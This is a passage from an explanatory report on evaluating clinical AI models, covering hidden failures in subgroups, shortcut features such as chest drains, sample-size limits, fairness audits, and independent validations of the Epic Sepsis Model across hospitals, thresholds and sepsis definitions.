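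The main example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the chest. Doctors commonly treat it with a drain, which shows clearly on an X-ray. In the test images from a large public collection, 80% of the patients labelled with pneumothorax already had a drain. A standard model for these images had an AUC of 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain, and 0.77 for cases without one.

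The chest drain is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but isn't part of the disease. A model that has learned to look for drains will do well on patients whose doctors have already found and treated the problem. Untreated pneumothorax can kill, so the model works worst for the patients who most need an alarm.

The three AUCs don't fit together exactly. If each had used the same images without pneumothorax, the overall AUC would be about 0.91, the 80:20 weighted average of 0.94 and 0.77. The comparisons must have differed somehow, so the size of the gap is less certain than it looks. Precision was also higher for cases with drains, at 90% against 60%, but part of that difference is expected because untreated cases are rarer. It is still easy to believe that the model does worse on cases without drains, because it missed many of them.

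Oakden-Rayner and colleagues list four conditions that tend to make a model perform poorly on a subgroup: the subgroup is rare, its labels are unreliable, its visible signs are subtle, or it lacks a shortcut that the model relies on elsewhere. Serious forms of a disease are often rarer than mild ones, so rarity alone can concentrate errors on the patients whom errors harm most.

Shortcuts can also come from the hospital or the equipment. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) mentions marks specific to one hospital's images and traces of the care a patient has received, and points out that the records available to developers often don't describe the groups that matter. Manufacturers rarely publish results by equipment. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, which covers products approved in Japan, found such figures for only three products. One lung nodule detector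 had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners, and its false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient across scanner manufacturers. The difference in sensitivity could easily be chance unless the test included about 1,000 nodules for each make of scanner, but the difference in false alarms is large enough to affect a radiologist's workload.

### Three ways to search

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for weak strata, and all of them need only the test data.

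One way to find such groups is to decide in advance which subgroups matter and have experts label the cases. A radiologist did this for a model that detects hip fractures, labelling 643 fractures by location and appearance. The model had an AUC of 0.994 and an overall sensitivity of 98.1%, so it missed about 12 fractures. But its sensitivity was 90.0% for subtle fractures and 91.1% for fractures through the neck of the thigh bone. Subtle fractures were 6% of the cases but about a third of the misses, and fractures through the neck of the bone were 13% of the cases but more than half of the misses.

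The same method worked on a set of limb X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". The AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Unreliable labels probably contributed to the low score for joint disease, since the original labels marked only 60% of those cases as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this failure would harm anyone, because degenerative joint disease is rarely urgent. Experts therefore have to judge which strata are clinically important as well as label them. The labelling takes a lot of their time, and it can't reveal a stratum that nobody thought of.

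Error review starts from the system's mistakes instead. A radiologist looks through the false positives and false negatives for something they have in common, which is how the team noticed the missing drains. This takes less work than labelling everything, and it can turn up a problem that nobody expected. But it depends on a person recognising the pattern, so a dangerous stratum with only two or three cases in the test set may well go unnoticed.

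Automated search is the third option. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a simple clustering algorithm to group the test images by the model's internal description of each one, then looked for clusters with very different error rates. Among pneumothorax cases, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. A doctor comparing the clusters would have a good chance of spotting the cause. The method failed on the limb X-rays, where 29% of the images in one cluster and 26% in the other showed hardware.

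*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a reason to expect more such failures. Training tends to make a model discard differences between images that don't help with its task, such as differences in how a technician took them. The model's internal description of the images may then contain little of those differences, even when they cause errors, and clustering can't separate images by differences missing from that description.

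For data in columns, a computer can try every combination of recorded features. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool that searches these combinations for groups with low AUC. It ranks groups such as "women under 30 in rural areas" by how far their AUC falls below the overall AUC. To avoid checking every combination, it calculates the lowest AUC that any smaller group within a given group could have, and skips those smaller groups if even that AUC would not be low enough to make the current list of worst groups. On a census data set, this cut one search from about 20 hours to about 12 minutes.

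A fast search doesn't help if the worst groups it finds score badly only by chance. In a plain search of the Adult data set, which has 48,842 records of people's incomes, the five worst groups contained 27 people on average and had AUCs about 0.92 below the overall figure. None passed a significance test on separate data. Siegl and colleagues therefore multiply the shortfall in AUC by the size of the group and by a measure of how evenly it is split between positive and negative cases. They keep only groups whose AUC is unusually low compared with 1,000 random samples of the same size and split, after correcting for the number of groups tested. With these changes, the five worst groups averaged 6,492 people and had AUCs about 0.06 below the overall figure. On a data set of only 690 credit applications, no group passed the test.

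To check that the tool could find a real failure, they chose a group of 54 people and reversed the order of their scores, which lowered the group's AUC from 0.90 to 0.10. The full method placed this group at the top of its list, but the plain search missed it. The result is encouraging, but the test was not hard, because few real failures are so extreme. The method did not find the group when they searched by the area under the precision-recall curve instead of AUC.

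SubROC compares AUC within each group, so it would also miss a group like group 2 in the bell-curve example, whose scores are all too low but in the right order. A developer can run a similar search for low sensitivity at the chosen threshold. Neither search could find the patients without chest drains unless someone had recorded the drains. The three approaches work best together. Clustering or error review can suggest a stratum, an expert can label it, and the developer can then measure the system's performance on it with a fresh set of cases.

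### How many cases a group needs

Measuring sensitivity in a group takes positive cases, and small groups have few of them. If sensitivity is $s$ and the group has $n$ positive cases, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

With 50 positive cases and a sensitivity of 80%, the margin of error is 11 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 69% or as high as 91%. Comparing two groups is harder because both estimates are uncertain. The table assumes a sensitivity of around 80% and gives the smallest gap that a significance test at the usual 5% level would detect four times out of five.

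| Positive cases in each group | Margin of error | Smallest gap reliably detected | People needed in each group at a base rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11 points | 22 points | 5,000 |
| 250 | ±5 points | 10 points | 25,000 |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 5 points | 100,000 |

A group's AUC can be estimated a little more precisely than its sensitivity. With 50 positive cases, thousands of negatives and an AUC of 0.80, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a margin of error of about 0.07. But reporting AUC by group is not enough, because AUC measures how well the system ranks positive cases above negative ones, not how many positive cases it misses at the threshold in use.

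Many published comparisons do not report their uncertainty. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) examined 28 fairness evaluations of AI hiring tools and found that only seven gave any estimate of how much their results might vary.

Testing many groups creates the opposite problem. If a system performs equally well on 20 groups, an auditor who tests each at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false finding, assuming the tests are independent. Corrections for multiple tests reduce this risk, but they also make real gaps harder to detect. It is therefore better to choose a few groups in advance, for clinical reasons or because earlier work suggests a problem, and to treat findings in any other group as tentative until new data confirm them.

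### When an audit finds nothing

An audit that reports no disparity may have failed to detect one. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested this in *KAISEN* by building artificial patient data with known flaws. They simulated 16 prediction tasks with 12,000 patients each, and compared groups defined by 15 characteristics, including race, age, income and insurance. Their main measure was the largest gap between any two groups in either sensitivity or false positive rate.

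AUC was a weak indicator of these gaps. In one of the diabetes models, insurance groups differed by at most about 0.10 in AUC but by as much as about 55 percentage points in error rates. As in the bell-curve example, the model ranked people within each group fairly well, but the groups' scores fell at different levels relative to the threshold.

Age illustrates the problem of small numbers. The largest gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not statistically significant in any of the 16 tasks. This does not show that the models treated age groups alike, because the smallest age group had only about 30 positive cases. Roy and colleagues calculated that the audit could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more. They recommend printing this minimum next to every result, but it should be only a rough guide, since several other gaps were significant in all 16 tasks despite being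 smaller than the minimums calculated for them.

Another part of the audit is designed to find the cause of a gap. It replaces the disadvantaged group's values with those of a reference group in the columns the auditor suspects are proxies for group membership, then measures how much the predictions change. When the columns were the right ones and the gap had a single cause, this method identified the cause in all 144 runs.

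The team then gave the audit unrelated columns. The models still had the same built-in flaw, but the audit never reported the model as the cause. In 36 of 48 runs it returned "no material disparity", just as a sound audit would if it had found nothing wrong, and in the other 12 it gave label errors as the cause. When both the model and the labels were at fault, it reported only one of them each time, because its rule allows only one answer.

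These results come from artificial data, so the rates don't carry over to real hospitals. The wrong columns also affect only the search for a cause. The earlier step, which compares error rates between recorded groups, doesn't use them and would still show the gap. A careful reader who saw both results could notice that a large gap contradicts a verdict of no disparity. To spot the problem from the verdict alone, a reader would need at least the list of columns the auditor tested and the reason for choosing them.

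### Models that tie overall but disagree about a group

Even a well-run audit covers only one model, which the developer has often picked from several with nearly the same AUC. Suppose the positive cases are split evenly between two groups. One model ranks those in group 1 above the negatives 95% of the time and those in group 2 only 75% of the time, while another model does the reverse. Both have an AUC of 0.85, and the choice between them decides which group gets the worse predictions. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. The care-management models trained on cost and on illness were a version of it, since they performed similarly overall but gave very different shares of Black patients the highest scores.

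*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) looks for such disagreements in predictions of death in intensive care. It compares a random forest, which combines many decision trees, with logistic regression on 50,650 admissions divided into 158 overlapping groups. In nine groups, the gap between the two models' AUCs was clearly larger than 0.05, and eight of those groups consisted of heart patients.

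The two models did not tie, which weakens the comparison. Their overall AUCs were 0.802 and 0.753, a gap well above the study's own limit of 0.02, as Adu Bonsu acknowledges. Some of the disagreement may simply mean that the random forest was better. Comparing the random forest with the study's boosted trees, which had an AUC of 0.791, would have been a fairer test.

For heart patients, though, the choice of model clearly mattered. Both models underestimated deaths among the tenth of patients they each rated most at risk, but logistic regression did so by more. The random forest predicted that 45% would die, and 54% did. Logistic regression predicted that 25% would die, and 40% did.

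The study also shows how quickly groups become too small to compare as more characteristics are used to define them. Of the groups defined by one characteristic, 75% had enough patients for a reliable comparison, compared with 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three. The group with the highest overall concern score, heart patients aged 80 or over, had 581 members, too few for a firm conclusion. In simulated groups of 25 patients with no real difference between the models, the method still reported a difference 61% of the time. The size of a group's gap in one part of the data was also almost unrelated to its concern score in another, with a rank correlation of 0.03. A developer should therefore be wary of any list of "most vulnerable groups" that comes from a single data set.

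If two models tie on AUC, comparing their errors in a few groups chosen beforehand takes little work and can help decide between them. Choosing the model that fails fewer people in the worst-served group may be possible without reducing overall performance.

### Correcting a failure

The right remedy depends on whether the system ranks people within the group badly or only scores the group as a whole too high or too low. In the bell-curve example, the ranking within group 2 was fine, and lowering the threshold for that group by half a standard deviation would raise its sensitivity to 80% but also raise its false positive rate to 17%. When Roy and colleagues tested separate thresholds in their artificial data, the gap in error rates between insurance groups shrank in all 48 runs, from 51 points to 22 on average. Using separate thresholds requires knowing each person's group at the time of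 the decision, and it may be unlawful or unacceptable for some groups and decisions.

Recalibrating the predicted risks within each group was much less reliable. It made them more accurate in 33 of the 48 runs, but it narrowed the gap in error rates in only 19 and widened it in 28. Better calibration for a group is therefore no evidence that the system now misses fewer cases in that group.

Changing the threshold will not fix the model that looks for chest drains, because it ranks untreated patients badly. People often suggest collecting more data in such cases. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tried this in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, using records from 12 American hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another, and measured the change in accuracy for White patients, Black patients and a group labelled "Other".

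At one hospital, adding data from any of the other sources improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but almost every source reduced accuracy for the "Other" group. Choosing sources with more patients from the target group, or with patients similar to the hospital's, did not reliably help that group. With only 400 test patients per hospital, the results for small groups are noisy, so some of the losses may be due to chance. Most hospitals would face the same noise when deciding whether added data had helped.

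Tan and colleagues found that accuracy in a group was lower when the share of patients the model flagged was far from the share who had the outcome. This is partly true by definition, since a model that flags 30% of a group with a base rate of 10% must be wrong about at least 20% of its members. Comparing the two shares is still a convenient check. The team got its best results by combining added data with recalibration. If no remedy works, the developer can restrict the system to patients for whom it works, provided staff can recognise those patients before relying on the score.

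### What published studies report

Published studies of commercial products seldom give the figures a buyer needs. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) covers 545 studies that tested 252 radiology products on patients. Of these, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age or ethnicity. Only 83 reported how well the product performed in any such group, and six of those left out how many patients the group contained. Nine studies reported performance by race or ethnicity.

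More recent studies were not noticeably more likely to report performance by group. The odds rose by about 4% a year, with a 95% interval from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. Studies paid for by the manufacturer were about as likely to report it as others, though the interval was too wide to rule out a large difference in either direction. In the review of Japanese products, no manufacturer's official product information gave performance by age, sex or ethnicity.

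A reader can at least work out how bad an unreported group could be. If overall sensitivity is $S$ and the group accounts for a share $x$ of the positive cases, its sensitivity can't be lower than

$$1 - \frac{1-S}{x}$$

or zero, if that is negative. Walston and colleagues applied this to a widely tested chest X-ray product, whose sensitivity averaged 84% across 27 studies. Women made up 47% of the patients, so their sensitivity could have been as low as 66%. For a group with 14% of the patients, such as Asian patients in a typical study, it could have been zero. These calculations use each group's share of all patients, and the real limits would be different if the group had more or less than its share of the disease. They are worst cases, and there is no sign that the product performs so badly for anyone. But an overall sensitivity of 84% doesn't rule it out.

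Pooling several studies could supply the missing numbers, but many studies are too small even to compare men with women. Walston and colleagues judged that 14 of 21 data sets used to test tuberculosis detectors might have too few patients. One study had 1,232 patients, about 10% of them with tuberculosis. To measure a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points for each sex, it would have needed 139 men and 139 women with the disease, or about 2,800 patients in total. Another study had 3,047 patients, but only 0.2% had tuberculosis, so it would have needed about 170,000.

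Pooling percentages from different studies also requires the number of patients in each group, which 27 of the 67 studies that reported performance by age did not give. A buyer should therefore ask the manufacturer how many positive cases each group contained and how many of them the system missed.

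## Testing at the site of use: the Epic Sepsis Model

Even if a manufacturer supplied all of these counts, they would describe only the hospitals where it ran its tests. A buyer elsewhere needs to know whether the system ranks the buyer's own patients as accurately, and whether the recommended threshold catches the same share of cases. An AUC from the buyer's hospital measures only the ranking.

### How a threshold can fail while AUC holds

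Suppose a second hospital has seven patients just like those in the first example, but the system scores each of them 0.2 lower because the doctors there order fewer blood tests. The patients are still in the same order, so the AUC is still 0.75. A threshold of 0.35 catches all three infections at the first hospital, with two false alarms, but only two infections at the second, with one false alarm. The second hospital would need a threshold of 0.15 to get the first hospital's results.

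Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023), in *The curious case of the test set AUROC*, point out that shifts in scores are common between data sets from different sources, and even between parts of one data set. They suggest measuring how far sensitivity and specificity drift when the threshold $t$ stays fixed:

$$\int_0^1 \Bigl[\bigl(\text{sens}_1(t)-\text{sens}_2(t)\bigr)^2+\bigl(\text{spec}_1(t)-\text{spec}_2(t)\bigr)^2\Bigr]\,dt$$

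The subscripts stand for the two data sets, and a score of 0 means that every threshold performs the same in both. For the two hospitals above, the score is about 0.13, although their AUCs are equal. Like AUC, this score averages over thresholds that nobody would use. A hospital that has already chosen a threshold learns more from the drift at that threshold, where sensitivity here falls by 33 percentage points and specificity rises by 25.

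A published sensitivity can hide the same problem. Researchers who choose the threshold after seeing the new hospital's results can always find one that catches, say, 60% of cases, but the hospital has to set its threshold before the patients arrive.

### Version 1 in Michigan

Epic Systems, one of the largest suppliers of electronic health records in the United States, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold that the hospital sets. Epic's documentation gave an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

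In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent validation of the Epic Sepsis Model. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, they examined about 38,500 hospitalisations, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At the threshold the hospital had adopted, the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations, and 12% of those alerts were correct. Alerts on a random 18% of hospitalisations would have caught about 18% of the cases, so the model did better than chance but much worse than would be expected from Epic's figures.

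Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic objected that the researchers had tested a "hypothetical" configuration, without the tuning that hospitals should do first. The company said the threshold of 6 was low and would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while attending doctors and nurses would need a higher one. But AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, and a higher threshold would have caught fewer cases than the third that the model caught at 6. Tuning could not have improved the ranking much either. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) describe version 1 in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* as a regression with fixed coefficients, so a hospital could change when the alert appeared but not how the model ordered its patients.

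Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The researchers had put the share of such patients at only 7%, and 183 is 7% of 2,552, so both figures seem to describe the same patients. The model raised alerts on roughly 6,900 hospitalisations, so staff would have checked about 38 patients for each of the 183. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long a check takes and how much a patient gains from earlier treatment.

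### Billing codes and antibiotics

Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's range comes from how each side defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis patients and timed onset by when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and discarded scores that came too late to help. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but objected that billing codes are imprecise, because hospitals bill differently, and that clinicians sometimes miss sepsis altogether.

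Another test of version 1, cited by Dutta and colleagues, fits this explanation. It used diagnosis codes as the label and found an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. It had different patients, so the label may not account for the whole difference. Dutta and colleagues' own test of version 2 compares labels more directly, because it applied three definitions of sepsis to the same scores from 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the northeastern United States.

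| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Share of encounters with sepsis | AUC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Based on SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

Using a different definition of sepsis changed the AUC by up to 0.09 for the same model and patients. The definition with the highest AUC had a lower area under the precision-recall curve than Sepsis-3, partly because fewer patients met it.

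Version 1 also used antibiotics as a predictor, which is a problem because doctors prescribe them when they already suspect an infection. Suppose that 70% of patients with sepsis and 10% of other patients receive antibiotics before they meet the criteria for sepsis, and that a model scores everyone on antibiotics as 1 and everyone else as 0. It puts 63% of pairs in the right order and ties on another 34%, which gives an AUC of 0.80. Before the doctors prescribe anything, every patient scores 0 and the AUC is 0.5. The model adds nothing to the doctors' judgment, yet its AUC falls within the range Epic reported.

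Researchers at the University of Michigan suspected that something similar was happening with Epic's model (*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions*, 2024). HealthITAnalytics reports that the AUC was 0.62 when the researchers counted scores up to the point where patients met the sepsis criteria. It fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when they left out scores that came after clinicians had recognised the illness. The second test is demanding because it uses only early scores, when patients show fewer signs of illness, but those are the scores that could give a doctor new information.

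### The same model in different hospitals

The model's results differ even between hospitals that use the same definition of sepsis. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

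*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two where fewer than 5% did. A higher rate of sepsis doesn't lower AUC by itself. A more likely cause is that, at hospitals with very ill patients, many people without sepsis have the same abnormal readings as people with it.

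Patel and colleagues calculated a pooled AUC of 0.65 across the studies of version 1 they included, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 0.70, all of it below Epic's range. The average covers only eleven sets of results, nine from the networked hospitals and two from the University of Michigan, and it leaves out the study that used diagnosis codes and found 0.83. The team attributes 99.7% of the variation between sites to real differences and advises readers to look at the full range. A hospital considering version 1 can therefore expect an AUC anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.72 on a clinical definition of sepsis, but can't tell in advance where in that range it will fall.

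The same threshold can give different results even within one health system. The model had nearly the same AUC in the two Michigan studies, 0.63 and 0.62, and both used a threshold of 6, but 12% of alerts were correct in the earlier study and 8% in the later one. Sepsis was also less common in the later data, occurring in 4.9% of hospitalisations rather than 6.6%. With the earlier study's sensitivity and false positive rate, that change alone would have reduced the share of correct alerts to about 9%.

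*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston, where the same threshold produced alerts on only 5% of them. A lower rate is unsurprising, because many emergency patients are less ill than people already in hospital, and the alert appeared only when a member of staff opened the patient's chart. Still, it means a hospital can't estimate its workload from another hospital's experience of the same threshold.

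The Houston results also depend heavily on the time window for counting sepsis after an alert. For sepsis within six hours, the model's sensitivity was 14.7% and its precision 7.6%. For sepsis at any time during the visit, they were 41.5% and 31.4%. But half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun, and the median warning time was 0 minutes. A buyer who relied on the 31.4% precision would therefore greatly overestimate how often the alert helps.

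According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic responded that most of the studies in the meta-analysis concerned first-generation models. The company also said that its current sepsis model can be adapted to each hospital and that customers are already advised to validate models locally. This is a fair point about the newer model, but it doesn't help patients at the more than 100 healthcare organisations that, by Epic's count, still used the old one in August 2025.

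### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It replaces the regression with a large set of decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients. Epic also changed the label to Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if doctors suspect an infection and the patient's organs begin to fail. Researchers usually infer the suspicion from orders for antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for bacteria.

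*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had adapted it to their own patients. To compare the sites, the researchers found the cutoff score that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
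| Share of encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate at that score | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The AUCs are close to Epic's own measurements of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the company's figures were a reasonable guide. Yet the score needed to catch 60% of cases was more than twice as high at Emory as at Michigan. Evidently, local training doesn't make the scores mean the same thing everywhere. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer cases than it expected, and it could not have predicted this from the AUC.

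MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's. Its false positive rate was a third of Oregon's, but sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth as at Oregon.

The researchers ran version 1 silently alongside version 2. Version 1's AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84, and version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. The comparison favours version 2 somewhat, because the hospitals had adapted only that version and because the test used the same definition of sepsis that version 2 was trained on. Doctors also saw only version 2's alerts during the study, and an alert may prompt the antibiotics and cultures that count towards a diagnosis under Sepsis-3. The share of patients with sepsis didn't change after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

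Version 2 also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or lactate (a blood test often used to check for sepsis), the AUC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. Dutta and colleagues found no loss for Sepsis-3 when they left out scores after orders for cultures or antibiotics, and they concluded that performance before clinical recognition was not significantly worse. But the AUC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, so the conclusion depends on which order marks recognition.

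The published sensitivity also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if a patient had no blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. They then excluded patients who developed sepsis during that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. At Michigan, getting laboratory results faster might therefore help detect more cases than improving the algorithm would.

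### Counting patients and counting alerts

The table counts each hospital stay as one case, but version 2 produces a new score every 15 minutes. A nurse responds to one alert at a time and wants to know whether that patient will soon become septic. At the same four sites, only 2% to 4% of individual scores above the same thresholds came within four hours of sepsis. Staff would have had to respond to between 24 and 69 such scores for each correct one.

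A longer window makes the same alerts look better, because sepsis two days later then counts as a success. At Emory, extending the window from four hours to the rest of the stay raised precision from 4% to 14%, while the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.76. The longer window might suit a decision to put a patient on a watchlist, but it is of little use in deciding whether a nurse should go to the bedside now.

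*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compares the two ways of counting on the same patients. The preprint covers 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals, which ran version 2 without adapting it to their patients or showing its scores to staff. The threshold was 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

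| | AUC | Precision | False alerts per correct alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per patient | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| Per prediction | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |
| Per prediction, with alerts muted for eight hours | 0.53 | not given | not given |

For the per-patient figures, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began. For patients who never developed it, they took the highest score of the whole stay. Choosing the score therefore required knowing the outcome. If a patient set off alerts for two days and became septic on the third, the method left out the alerts from the first two days, although staff would have had to respond to them.

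The number of scores per patient also affects the AUC. Suppose the scores are random. A patient with sepsis has eight hours of scores, or 32, and a patient without it has 4.7 hours, the median stay in that group, or about 19 scores. The highest of 32 random numbers beats the highest of 19 with a probability of 32/51, so a model that contains no information would have an AUC of 0.63. If the patient without sepsis stayed for 30 hours, the AUC would be 0.21. About a quarter of the patients without sepsis stayed at least that long, so this effect can raise or lower the AUC. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the method inflates AUC overall.

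Short visits also raise the per-patient AUC by adding easy comparisons, as in the example of the clinic and the screening programme. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. The AUC was 0.89 over all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for 74% of the sepsis cases.

### Why the per-prediction results disagree

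The per-prediction AUC of 0.62 is far below those in the other two studies. The model's AUC was between 0.75 and 0.86 at the four health systems for sepsis within four hours, and 0.84 at Mass General Brigham for sepsis within eight hours. The hospitals in those two studies had adapted the model, but the Boston-area hospitals in the preprint had not, so local training may explain some of the gap.

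A difference in the calculation probably matters more. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUC for each hour of the stay, starting two hours after admission, and averaged them, giving more weight to hours with more patients. Each hourly AUC compares only patients who have been in hospital for the same length of time. The other studies pooled scores from all hours, so they also compared patients who had just arrived with patients on their fifth day.

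Suppose that 80% of the scores followed by sepsis, but only 20% of the other scores, come from the early hours of a stay. Suppose also that every early score is higher than every later one, and that the AUC is 0.60 within each group. The average AUC is then 0.60, but the AUC for all scores together is 0.83. Real scores don't separate so neatly, but the Boston data partly fit this pattern. In those data, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission, and 13.6% of scores in the first two hours reached the threshold, compared with less than 3% later.

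Local training is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because the model without it still had a per-patient AUC of 0.86, well within the four health systems' range of 0.82 to 0.92. The researchers could settle the question by calculating one AUC for all their scores together. Hour-by-hour results are closer to what an alert adds at the bedside, since staff already know that a patient has just arrived. But an average over hours can be unstable, because the AUCs for later hours are based on the few patients who develop sepsis late in their stay.

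Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for several hours to spare their staff, which causes a different problem. Suppose a patient sets off an alert at hour 2 and becomes septic at hour 11, and the score stays above the threshold throughout. The first alert counts as false because sepsis didn't begin within eight hours. Without muting, a correct alert would follow at hour 3, but an eight-hour mute delays the next alert until hour 10, an hour before sepsis begins. Tuttle and colleagues think early alerts often silenced useful later ones in this way.

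Muted alerts may still be useful even with an AUC of 0.53. If the first alert leads a nurse to keep watching the patient, muting alerts for the next eight hours may do no harm, but the AUC doesn't account for this. In the four-system study, a simulated eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts but left precision low. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should therefore test the model with the same muting rule.

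### High AUC and low sensitivity in young patients

At a threshold of 25, the per-patient results from Boston varied widely by age, so a hospital has to check its threshold in different groups of patients.

| Age | Sepsis cases | AUC | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 0.87 | 35.2% | 0.8% | 22.9% |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 0.86 | 58.9% | 8.9% | 15.6% |
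| Over 69 | 550 | 0.75 | 67.1% | 32.2% | 13.7% |

The model had its highest AUC in the youngest group but missed nearly two thirds of the sepsis cases there. In the oldest group, the AUC was much lower, yet the model caught about two thirds of the cases. This is probably because young patients get lower scores, whether or not they have sepsis, so fewer of them reach the alert threshold of 25. A patient with sepsis in the youngest group is only about half as likely to trigger an alert as one in the oldest group, but someone who checked for fairness by comparing AUCs would conclude that the model serves older patients worst.

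The sensitivity for patients under 34 is based on only 54 cases, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 22% to 48%. Even the top of that range is well below the sensitivity for patients over 69, which is accurate to within about 4 percentage points. The gap is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, though its size could be quite different in another sample.

A lower threshold for patients under 34 would be easy to justify, because fewer than 1% of those without sepsis currently set off an alert. The choice is harder for older patients, because nearly a third of those without sepsis already set off alerts, but a higher threshold would miss more sepsis cases in the group that has the most. To reduce both false alerts and missed cases among older patients, the model would have to rank their risk more accurately.

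### Running the model silently

Given these results, a hospital should test the model locally before showing anyone its alerts. Patel and colleagues recommend at least running a model silently first, so that it scores real patients as they arrive but staff don't see the results. A poor threshold then can't harm anyone, and the alerts can't influence the label by prompting doctors to order antibiotics and cultures. The hospitals in the four-system study could not test both versions this way because they already relied on the alerts for patient care, so it is best to test silently before the model goes live.

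Mass General Brigham set a good example. It trained version 2 on about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023, then ran it silently from March to August 2024 without changing it. Smaller hospitals may have less data, but Patel and colleagues report that Epic advises training on at least 35,000 encounters.

Before the silent run, the hospital should write down which definition of sepsis it will use, how soon after an alert sepsis must begin for the alert to count as correct, and how it will count patients who develop sepsis before the first reliable score. The studies above show that each of these choices can change the results as much as a move to another hospital. Mass General Brigham's researchers reviewed 35 patient records to check that their software was identifying sepsis correctly. A larger review could include patients whom doctors never treated for sepsis, since a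 case can't qualify under Sepsis-3 unless someone ordered antibiotics.

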